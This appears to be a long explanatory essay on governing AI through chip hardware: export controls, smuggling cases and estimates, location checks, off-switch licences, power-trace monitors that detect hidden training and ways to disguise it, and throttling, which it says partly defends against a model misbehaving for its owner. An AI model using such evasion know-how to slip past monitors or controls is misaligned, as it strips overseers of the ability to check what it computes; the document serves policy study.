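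Nvidia said on November 30, 2026, that it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional. It also signalled that it could support government limits on exports to American adversaries, which The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* calls a notable shift. Three days later, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified at a Senate hearing on the company's compliance with export controls.

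Fleet Intelligence tracks the condition and inventory of a customer's chips. It combines this data with communication delays to estimate where the chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, enough for about three of the 90-day runs. Nvidia doesn't require every buyer to use it, and it runs on servers that the customer controls, so it is better at helping honest companies prove compliance than at catching a determined smuggler.

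Nvidia can impose such a condition because its customers want more chips. Rudometkin said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. Meta had no similar influence over the Chinese researchers who used Llama.

### Attestation

The signature in a location check is a simple form of attestation, in which a chip cryptographically proves its identity or what software it is running. Nvidia's H100 already has the main components. Nvidia fuses a secret key into each chip at the factory, and the chip accepts only firmware (its built-in software) that carries a valid signature. The chip can then sign a report that someone elsewhere can verify.

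Nvidia developed these features for cloud security. A hospital that rents an H100 can use attestation to check that the cloud company hasn't set up the chip in a way that exposes patients' records. The cloud company, which owns the chip, has reason to cooperate because it wants the hospital's business. But a government enforcing an export control may be dealing with an owner who wants to defeat the check and can take the chip apart in a laboratory.

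Hardware protections can also fail. Intel's SGX, a protected area inside ordinary processors, had a series of flaws that let attackers access data it was supposed to protect. Ansari therefore argues that no chip can resist every attack by a state, so governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering. Inspectors could then examine a chip that shows signs of tampering or ask its owner to explain them.

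Attestation also works better for one chip than for a large cluster. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that Nvidia's protected mode on the H100 did not yet support work spread across several chips, while a leading training run uses thousands. This limit matters mainly for proving what a whole cluster has computed, which Ansari says still requires research. It isn't a problem for location checks, because each chip can be checked separately.

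### Licences and off-switches in the chip

The most ambitious proposals would make a chip stop working unless someone renewed its licence. Researchers at RAND described a scheme in which a GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. At that speed, the 90-day training run would take about 25 years. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence, but a customer who cheats Intel has much less at stake than a state that wants to train a leading model.

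James Petrie, a hardware security researcher, has proposed a design that would be harder to disable. It puts thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each controlling a piece of logic that the chip needs. Each circuit has a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works, and it blocks its piece of logic when the allowance reaches zero. An attacker would have to defeat a large number of these circuits. Each one needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

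A different design places a second processor between the AI chip and the outside world, in an enclosure that destroys the secrets stored inside if someone opens it. This processor could count the chip's operations and enforce a limit. It would be easier to protect than thousands of exposed circuits, but a single successful attack would defeat it. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. The H100 already has counters for its operations, though engineers built them to find faults and the owner can access them through the firmware.

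Another idea is to limit how fast a chip can exchange data with chips outside an approved group. One proposal would set the limit at 1 gigabyte per second. Small groups of chips could then run models normally, but developers would struggle to combine them into a large training cluster. Ansari rates this as speculative, partly because new training methods need less communication between chips.

Off-switches also raise a political problem that location checks largely avoid. Whoever could renew or refuse the licences would have power over every country that depended on the chips, and a hacker who gained that power could shut down hospitals and banks along with AI developers. Some designs would require several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but foreign buyers might still prefer a slower chip that nobody else can turn off.

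According to the research Ansari reviewed in April 2026, none of these designs had a working prototype. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* itself called remote enforcement through hardware highly speculative. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough chips. If the companies started at the beginning of 2027, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, older chips without an off-switch would make up much of the world's supply.

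## How are hardware controls evaded, and how much gets through?

Controls on chips can fail in two ways. People can evade them by smuggling chips into a country barred from buying them or by renting chips in another country, which better enforcement reduces. The controls can also become less effective even when everyone obeys them, which enforcement can't prevent, because developers learn to train equally capable models on fewer chips and the restricted country learns to make its own.

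### Smuggling through third countries

In a typical smuggling case, a company that can legally buy the chips claims it will use them itself, then ships them to China. Selling the chips within China is legal, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), so those that arrive can enter a fairly open market.

In November 2025 American prosecutors charged two Americans and two Chinese nationals with sending hundreds of Nvidia chips to China through a front company, Janford Realtor. The shipments included at least 50 H200s, according to *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025). In December a court unsealed the guilty plea of Alan Hao Hsu, a Texan, in a scheme involving $160 million of H100s and H200s. Hsu's company had almost no assets, and more than $50 million came from companies and people with ties to China, according to *Houston-area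 man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (KEDT, 2025). Prosecutors called Hsu's conviction the first for diverting AI chips.

A much larger case followed in March 2026. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks in spring 2025. The accused are a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, a manager at its Taiwan office and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October. The charges against the other two remain allegations, and Super Micro is not a defendant. Law360's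 *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that federal authorities also arrested the owner of a California technology company in October, accusing him of smuggling another $300 million of servers to China.

The Super Micro case shows how an inspection can fail. According to the indictment, the conspirators set out thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's auditors in August 2025, after the real servers had left for China, and later used some of the replicas to deceive a Commerce Department inspector. This can fool anyone who only counts boxes and reads labels. A replica can't sign a message with a chip's secret key, so the location checks Congress is considering would probably have exposed the deception.

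### Estimating what nobody declares

Prosecutions reveal only the smuggling that investigators discover. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, tried to estimate the rest for 2024. Its median estimate was around 140,000 chips, but the true number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The median number of chips would have provided about 10% of the computing power that China acquired for training that year.

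The method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI, which reused much of the CNAS model, used ranges of 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. Middle values of about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each give a total of 120,000 chips. The total ranges from fewer than 8,000 chips with the two lowest values to 1.8 million with the two highest. Those extremes are unlikely, but the evidence is too limited to support a precise estimate.

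Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A chip two and a half times as fast as an H100 counts as two and a half H100s. The estimate combines two methods. One starts from court documents and investigative reporting, which describe diverted or missing chips equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI lowered this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. The other method, based on sellers, gave 700,000.

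The documented total could change a lot, because two cases account for about nine-tenths of it. One is the Super Micro case. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed has said there is "no evidence" that it sent chips to China, and it has hired a law firm to count them, according to the Associated Press. If the missing chips turned up, the documented total would fall by about two-fifths.

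The share of smuggling that investigators detect is even less certain. Epoch AI considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible and used a central estimate of 25%, based partly on analogies with tax evasion and corporate fraud. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a lower total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. News of the Super Micro case alone had raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000, and another large indictment could raise it again.

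Trade records provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods merely passing through a port, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three routes to Chinese users, including direct purchase by universities and research institutions.

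### Is the leak big enough for a leading model?

ChinaTalk added up all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including chips they rent abroad.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
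| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

On these figures, smuggled chips make up about a sixth of the total and a quarter of the chips inside China. Epoch AI's higher estimate would make them roughly a third of the chips inside China, but only 3% of the world's AI computing power. Smuggling therefore matters a great deal to Chinese developers, but it has not brought China close to the United States in total computing power.

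A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of smuggled chips, measured in H100s, is 20 times that, and its low estimate is nine times. At the average price in the Super Micro case, the $510 million of servers that allegedly went to China within weeks had the computing power of about 29,000 H100s. That is several times the 6,400 needed to match the largest training run that Chinese developers had completed by October 2026. A single large smuggling scheme could therefore supply a leading Chinese project.

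Most buyers probably get far fewer chips. One seller told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. In 90 days, 300 H100s could complete less than 1% of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, and 2,000 could complete about 6%. Orders of this size can support research, training smaller models and running models that are already trained.

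Even a buyer with enough chips has to connect them and keep them working. Nvidia provides no repairs or support for smuggled products, and its spokesman told Maruccia that building a data centre from them would be extremely difficult, though Nvidia has an interest in making smuggling look futile. ChinaTalk considers it an open question how easily engineers outside Nvidia could fix the hardware. A developer with 32,000 chips also needs some for experiments and for serving customers, so it can't devote them all to one training run for three months.

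Prices also indicate how much the controls restrict supply. Smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. That is a heavy surcharge on a billion-dollar project, but a well-funded company can pay it. Tighter rules also attract more smugglers. After the United States restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China, more than $1 billion of smuggled AI chips reached China between April and July 2025.

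A change in government policy can let through more chips than smuggling does. The think tank IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January 2026 rule on H200 sales could permit exports of up to one million chips. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so exports on that scale would exceed Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

### Renting chips abroad

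The largest source in ChinaTalk's table is renting chips abroad, which involves no smuggling. A Chinese company barred from importing an advanced chip can rent time on one in another country. In March 2025, for example, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and bring the finished models home, according to Wall Street Journal reporting described by Fortune (2025). A trained model is a file, so restrictions on where chips are located do not prevent it from being moved elsewhere.

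ChinaTalk's least certain estimate is its figure of about one million H100-equivalents. It starts from known or reported projects, such as a ByteDance cluster in southern Malaysia, and adds an allowance for undiscovered ones. ChinaTalk doubts that the rented chips are much use for large training runs, because signals take time to travel between China and the data centre. That objection seems weak, because chips mostly exchange data with others in the same building during training, and the engineers who flew to Malaysia had found a way to get their data there.

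For years American officials treated this kind of rental as legal, in line with the Bureau of Industry and Security's general advice on cloud computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes that advice. The rule of November 19, 2026 changed the officials' position by making the use of a data centre a reason to require a licence for its chips.

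The new test measures total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 758 H100s or 223 of the newer B300s would exceed the threshold.

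The rule covers several ways of evading it. It counts foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies as Chinese. It also adds together data centres that operate as a single pool, so dividing a cluster between two buildings doesn't avoid the restrictions. The exporter must find out how a data centre checks its own customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't say, the law presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use. The rule can also apply to chips already installed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator needs permission if it later begins providing the restricted access.

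A data centre can still stay just below the rule's threshold with 757 H100s, which could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. That is only 2% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, but it is enough to train smaller models. The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have never been exported. A Chinese company could therefore face fewer restrictions under this rule when renting chips in Virginia than in Malaysia.

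A data centre or its customer can also lie to the exporter. The rule penalises missing answers, but an exporter may accept a false answer supported by plausible documents. Companies in both the Hsu and Super Micro cases misrepresented their shipments or their role. A tenant can set up a front company more easily than a smuggler can hide a warehouse of servers.

An exception also covers chips used only to recommend products or content, such as videos in a social media feed. Companies using it must file a report, according to Holland & Knight. Verifying the report would require knowing what the chips are computing, which is much harder than knowing where they are.

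The bureau's authority is uncertain too, since Congress hasn't passed the Remote Access Security Act, which the bureau had supported. The bureau now maintains that a 2023 rule has always required a licence when a Chinese company is the main remote user of a data centre, and it has invited companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Firms that relied on the earlier advice may well challenge this in court.

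Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence, so the rule's full effect won't be visible before mid-February 2027.

### Chips in the owner's hands

Technical safeguards could make smuggling and hidden rentals easier to detect, but they have to work on a machine the suspect owns. The owner can attack the safeguards or cut the chip off from the network it uses to report. A state can practise attacks on many chips and needs only one method that works.

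Location checks can't track a chip that is switched off, so a smuggler could switch chips off before shipping them and keep them from responding to any later check. The checks would show that the chips had stopped responding, but not where they had gone. If 5,000 chips in Malaysia stopped responding on the same day, an inspector could ask why. But single chips also stop responding when they break or sit in storage, so an inspector would have to either ignore small losses or investigate many innocent ones.

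New requirements also do little about chips that smugglers have already delivered. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the leading designers had supplied about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Some of these chips have keys that a location check could use, but their owners would have to install the software, and a smuggler's customer has no reason to. Smuggled chips can keep training and running models, though they will become less valuable as they fail or fall behind newer ones.

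### Needing fewer chips

Better training methods weaken a chip control even if no one smuggles anything. How much they weaken it depends on how quickly they reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and the computation needed to match it falls threefold each year. The last column also assumes that the price of computing power falls by 30% a year, the rate given by Astral Codex Ten.

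| Years from now | FLOP needed | H100s for 90 days | Cost of equivalent chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | $1.3 billion |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,700 | $300 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | $70 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | $16 million |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 400 | $4 million |

During the fourth year, the project would drop below the 758-chip threshold in the November rule without anyone splitting a cluster or lying to an exporter. A few months after that year ended, the requirement would fall to 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 320 chips, which would draw less than half a megawatt and fit in an ordinary commercial building.

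The timing depends heavily on the assumed rate. The hundredfold reduction would take between six and seven years if the requirement only halved each year, but less than three if it fell fivefold a year.

This rate is easy to confuse with the falling price of using AI. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. That is the cost to users, which can fall because companies train smaller models, run them more efficiently or buy cheaper chips. A small model that is cheap to run may still have been expensive to train. Using 13 in the calculation above would cut the time needed for a hundredfold reduction to under two years, without evidence that training requirements are falling that fast.

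Efficiency gains also help developers with many chips. If leading training runs kept doubling in size every six months, they would be more than 200 times larger after four years, when 400 chips could reproduce today's model. So a chip control can keep a rival behind while the leaders keep growing, but it can only delay when the rival reaches any particular ability. That is a serious limitation if the aim is to keep a dangerous skill from everyone. A regulator could compensate by lowering its thresholds each year, but it would then have to inspect more sites, including smaller ones.

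### Chips made in China

A country can also make its own chips instead of buying them from foreign suppliers. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have made about 904,000 H100-equivalents, twice its estimate for smuggled chips. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of these. On paper, its Ascend 910C has roughly three-quarters of an H100's speed and the older 910B about a third, but ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips always perform as advertised.

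The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Huawei is not catching up with Nvidia. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, lacks the most advanced lithography machines and has to use an older process, so Huawei has tried to make up for weaker chips by producing more of them. The council assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia is growing faster.

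Huawei can fall behind Nvidia and still make enough chips for a large training run. China's existing stock of domestic chips has, on paper, 28 times the computing power of the 32,000 H100s in the example. Most of those chips are already in use or scattered, and some may be unreliable, but it is increasingly hard to argue that foreign controls alone could prevent China from training a model at that scale. The controls are more likely to preserve an American lead.

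The November rule tries to slow this down by tightening the conditions under which foreign factories can make chips for Chinese designers. Meanwhile, China is helping its own chipmakers by restricting foreign chips. According to Epoch AI, it restricted imports of the H20 after the United States lifted its own restrictions on the chip in July 2025. Chinese authorities have also reportedly told technology companies to use domestic chips. A drop in smuggling could therefore be the result of Chinese policy rather than American enforcement.

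### Training spread over many places

If developers could train a leading model on chips scattered around the world, inspectors would have no single, conspicuous building to look for. But in July 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, put the largest successful decentralised run at only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model. He gives no source for the figure, but it is consistent with the models of up to 10 billion parameters that startups have trained over ordinary internet connections. If training a leading model takes at least 10²⁶ FLOP, 0.1% of that is at least 10²³ FLOP, and 32 H100s in one room could do 10²³ FLOP in 90 days. The run Alexander describes also used specialised AI chips, so it is little evidence that laptops would work.

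Phones and home computers would be much worse for secret training. Alexander cites an estimate from Plan A that training one leading model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. A government might conceivably recruit that many devices, but not in secret. The same estimate suggests that the danger will increase if the world makes many more consumer devices. At current growth rates, production would roughly double by the mid-2030s. At that point, the options under Plan A would include capping sales or redesigning consumer chips so that they can't train AI.

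Improvements in efficiency make these figures less reassuring over time. In the threefold example, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only 10²³ after a little more than six years. Decentralised training at today's scale could then reproduce it, even if networking never improved. A few medium-sized data centres joined by fast connections are a more immediate concern than millions of phones, which is presumably why the November rule counts linked sites together.

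### Two readings of DeepSeek

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with models that came close to the best American ones, despite more than two years of American restrictions on chip sales to China. Critics took this as proof that the controls had failed. Supporters replied that DeepSeek had mostly benefited from gaps in the rules and would have done even better with more chips.

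DeepSeek says in its papers that it trained its models on H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first American controls. It calculated about as fast as an H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The chips were legal to sell to China until October 2023, and ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 116,000 of them. In raw computing power, that would be enough for three or four of the 10²⁶ FLOP runs at once. If DeepSeek's account is accurate, a badly chosen threshold explains its success better than evasion does.

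Gregory Allen told Congress that DeepSeek had good reason to give this account whether or not it was true. H100s were never legal to buy in China, so admitting to using them would have meant admitting to a violation of American law. Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but industry sources described large H100 smuggling operations by early 2024. If DeepSeek did use smuggled chips, that would be evidence that enforcement had failed, and its models would have needed more computing power than it admitted.

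DeepSeek's efficient methods are also inconclusive evidence about whether the controls worked. A chip shortage gives engineers a strong reason to save computation, so unusually efficient training could be a sign that the controls were hurting. It also shows that they hurt less than the drop in chip supply would suggest. But DeepSeek published much of what it learned, and American companies could apply the same methods to far larger clusters.

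The reported delays to GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 are somewhat better evidence that chip limits are slowing Chinese developers, but Reuters's sources blamed defences against distillation as well as the loss of rented computing power.

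## Can hardware controls limit how an existing model is used?

A chip shortage may delay GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4, but it does nothing about the copies of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded. To replace rules on how people use AI, hardware controls would have to work on downloaded models too, but running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

### One model on eight chips

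Take a model with two trillion parameters, a size that Kimi K3 has reached. Developers often compress a finished model by rounding each parameter to one of 16 values, usually with little loss of quality. Each parameter then needs four bits, or half a byte, so the weights take up:

2 × 10¹² parameters × 0.5 bytes = 10¹² bytes, or 1,000 GB

An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 GB. That holds the weights and leaves 128 GB for the text the model is processing. The 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 32,000 chips, or 4,000 times as many.

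If an H200 costs about as much as an H100, the eight chips would cost roughly $320,000. Few individuals could pay that, but a criminal group might, and renting is cheaper. Even at CNAS's lowest estimate, 10,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, enough for 1,250 eight-chip servers if they were all H200s. Bigger models would still need relatively few chips. Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion parameters, whose compressed weights would fit on 18 to 36 H200s.

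Smaller models need much less memory. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) lists the memory of nine Nvidia processors, from laptop to data centre. For some of these, the table shows the largest model whose four-bit weights would fit. The practical limit is somewhat lower, because the model also needs memory for the text it processes.

| Hardware | Memory | Largest model |
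|---|---|---|
| Laptop with an RTX 4050 | 6 GB | 12 billion parameters |
| Desktop with an RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 64 billion |
| One H200 | 141 GB | 282 billion |
| Eight H200s | 1,128 GB | 2.3 trillion |
| Eight B200s | 1,536 GB | 3.1 trillion |

Laptops and desktops are consumer hardware, which proposals for governing AI generally leave out, as Rahman and Tajdari note. Developers also make small models easy to run at home. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026, came with official instructions and compressed versions for local use, according to Gomes. The smallest models don't need a graphics chip. Gomes cites a test in which a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote at least 10 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, faster than most people read.

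A model that fits on a desktop performs far worse than Kimi K3 on long tasks, but it can write a convincing message, which is most of what a fraudster needs. Small models are also improving. The price of using a model that performs as well as GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford figures that Gomes cites, partly because smaller models reached that level. A desktop model in late 2026 can probably do many tasks that required a data centre a year or two earlier.

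Controls on chips can limit how many copies of a model people run and how fast the copies run, but they do little to stop one person from running a single agent.

### What measurements of a chip reveal

Governments would find it hard to control how a model is used by monitoring chip activity, because running a model involves a long series of multiplications and additions whatever the request. The model turns the text into numbers and combines them with the same weights, whether the request is for a recipe, a fraudulent message or the next command for software running an agent. The model works as an agent only when ordinary software, often on another computer, acts on its replies.

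Training uses a chip differently from running a finished model. After processing each batch of text, the chip must also work out how to change the model's weights, which takes about twice as much computation as processing the text, and then update them. This extra work affects the chip's power use, temperature and memory. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine built-in readings once a second during about 1,400 runs of different programs. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, although it mistook about 3% of the other work for training. The method depends on genuine readings, and the chip's owner controls the software that reports them.

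An inspector can avoid that software by measuring the electricity directly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power supply of one H200. They could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models their classifier had not seen. They also disguised training in four ways, each of which slowed it by 28% to 69%, but their best detector still caught at least 98% of the recordings of disguised training.

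*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 24, 2026) describes a way to check what a chip is being used for by measuring its supply current. The owner declares what the chip will do, an inspector records the current during that work, and a monitor later flags any current that looks different from the recording. In a test on one H200 GPU, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, the test model had only 168 million parameters, and the monitor can fail without warning if the owner tampers with the original recording.

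These methods could help inspectors confirm that a data centre isn't secretly training a new model, but they reveal much less about how people use a finished one. Kimpson's monitor could distinguish a model reading a prompt from a model writing an answer. Agents do a lot of reading because the scaffold keeps sending them the history, but an assistant that summarises contracts for a lawyer also reads a lot, so heavy reading isn't enough to identify an agent. A sensor on a power cable also can't distinguish a message to a customer from a message to a fraud victim.

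A more intrusive device could look at the data. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose the kind of sealed enclosure described earlier, in which a second processor can inspect everything going in and out of the AI chip. They accept that even this processor couldn't identify misuse in general, because misuse depends on what people do with the result. The dispute over Fable showed that a search for flaws in a program looks the same whoever asks for it. In that case, Anthropic at least had its customers' accounts and past requests as evidence.

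### Why uranium is a poor comparison

People use AI chips for countless ordinary purposes, so to stop only the dangerous uses, somebody would have to examine everyone's work. Supporters of strict chip controls often compare the chips to uranium, which governments track around the world. But in large quantities uranium has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can watch the mines, enrichment plants and reactors without watching the people who use the electricity. AI chips are more like the electricity, because both have many ordinary uses.

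A specialist in AI workloads who advised the US government on chip export controls spent months looking for a mechanism that would block dangerous uses while preserving other users' privacy. The specialist concluded that probably no such mechanism exists, though some export controls and checks on chip buyers were still justified.

Designs published in 2025 and 2026 don't overturn that conclusion, but they could restrict use more crudely by tying a model to certain chips, making chips stop working unless they regularly receive permission, or slowing chips down.

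### Locking a model to approved chips

Petrie and colleagues call the first of these controlled deployment. It would work roughly as follows:

1. A developer trains a model on protected chips, which encrypt the weights before releasing them.
2. The developer makes an encrypted copy for each approved chip, which only that chip's secret key can unlock.
3. The approved chip unlocks the weights inside its enclosure and runs them only with the required safeguards.

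Hardware controls could let a hospital abroad run a leading model on its own premises without showing its patients' records to the developer. The hospital couldn't copy the weights, retrain the model or switch off the safeguards. This would limit use more strongly than any licence. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a related device, the secure weight module, which would store a model and do all its computation behind a tamper-resistant boundary, with only a minimal interface to the outside.

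Both designs work only if the enclosure can resist tampering by its owner and no readable copy of the weights exists anywhere else, so a single leak would defeat them. They also cannot restrict Kimi K3, because anyone can already read its weights. And a model of that size needs several chips working together, which the H100's protected mode still did not support in April 2026.

To restrict a published model, chips would have to block any weights that nobody had approved. A list of banned files wouldn't be enough, because changing one parameter makes a different file. A list of permitted files could exclude Kimi K3, but then every company that adapted an open-weight model would need approval for each new version. The chip would also have to recognise a model disguised as another kind of calculation, and a lot of scientific software uses the same arithmetic.

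The chip company Taalas has, for commercial reasons, gone further than any of these proposals. It builds a single model permanently into the silicon of each chip, so the owner can't load a different model. The chip produces about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times as fast as a GPU, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). This design restricts use only if the owner can't also get an ordinary chip.

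### Chips that need permission to keep running

An off-switch triggered by a signal is easy to defeat, since the owner can put the chip somewhere the signal doesn't reach. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) therefore designed the security circuits described earlier to stop the chip unless it keeps receiving permission. Each circuit generates a random number, and an authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number. A valid licence adds to the circuit's usage allowance, which returns to zero whenever the chip loses power.

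The licence covers the chip but does not restrict what it runs, so its holder can run a chatbot, an agent or a weather forecast. To stop somebody from misusing a model, the authority would first have to learn about the misuse in some other way, then work out which chips were involved and refuse to renew their licences. That could be useful after an investigation. Petrie leaves open who should receive permission.

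The design is mainly meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. Defeating the circuits on that many chips would be a huge job. Someone who wants to run one existing model would have to defeat them on only eight, though that would still be difficult.

A government could also exempt small users. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip whose licence expires could fall back on simple rules, such as a maximum cluster size, instead of shutting down. If the maximum were eight chips or more, the owner could keep running a two-trillion-parameter model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends developing licences that work offline and limits on which chips can work together, without waiting for the full sealed-enclosure design. Limits on clusters would hinder training much more than use.

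### Slowing a model down

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes a milder response for cases where nobody is sure that anything is wrong. Running a large model involves moving huge amounts of data between a chip's memory and its arithmetic circuits. The proposed design adds controls that slow this movement, for example by shrinking the chip's fast temporary memory or delaying its responses.

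In simulations of an A100, an older Nvidia chip, the strongest settings cut performance by up to 80%. Some controls mainly slowed the reading of prompts, and others the writing of answers. Each took effect in well under a second. Most of the six non-AI programs tested slowed down far less, so a data centre could slow a suspicious model without stopping its other work.

The controls would need new chips, and the simulations assume that nobody can alter the circuits. They also assume that something else detects the danger and sends a trusted signal. The design is partly a defence against a model that misbehaves while working for an honest owner, who would want the throttle to work. An owner misusing a model would have reason to block the signal. Even if the signal arrived, the model would still do what its user asked, but at a fifth of the speed.

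### The chips already in use

All three designs would leave today's chips largely unaffected for years. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build such controls into all leading chip designs. Older chips would then remain useful for developing leading models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the change would be complete between autumn 2030 and late 2034.

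That estimate applies to training, where old chips eventually become too slow to compete. To run an existing model, an old chip only has to keep working. Eight H200s that can hold a two-trillion-parameter model today will still be able to hold it in 2034. The transition would therefore last much longer for controls on use than for controls on training.

Governments could add security hardware to existing servers or change the chips' firmware. Petrie and Aarne consider both quicker than designing new chips, but an added part is easier to separate from the chip, and firmware depends on the chip's existing physical protection. Either could work in a data centre that accepts inspections, but somebody hiding a server would not install them.

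Petrie and colleagues concede that determined people will always find some chips outside the system, and that their proposal could probably govern only the models that need the most computing power. With controlled deployment, it might also cover widespread use of those models, but only if the weights never leave the protected chips.

### The open-weight paradox

Gomes goes further and argues that governments should regulate the hardware that runs open-weight models instead of restricting the models' release. Restricting access may make AI less safe, because people who lose a legitimate source turn to one that nobody supervises. It would also hurt poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer GPUs, so for many governments a downloaded model is the only AI they can run under their own control.

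The point about poorer countries is convincing, but the evidence that restrictions push people towards riskier sources is weaker. Gomes cites a 2025 survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that people ignore workplace rules, but employees who open a prohibited chatbot in a browser are mostly using a hosted model, whose provider can still monitor them.

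The larger problem is that the proposed hardware rules wouldn't do the job of the restrictions they are meant to replace. Gomes suggests starting with three:

- protected chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set size;
- the most capable models run only as registered copies, which nobody can duplicate;
- chips check in regularly with an authority and lose some of their abilities if they don't.

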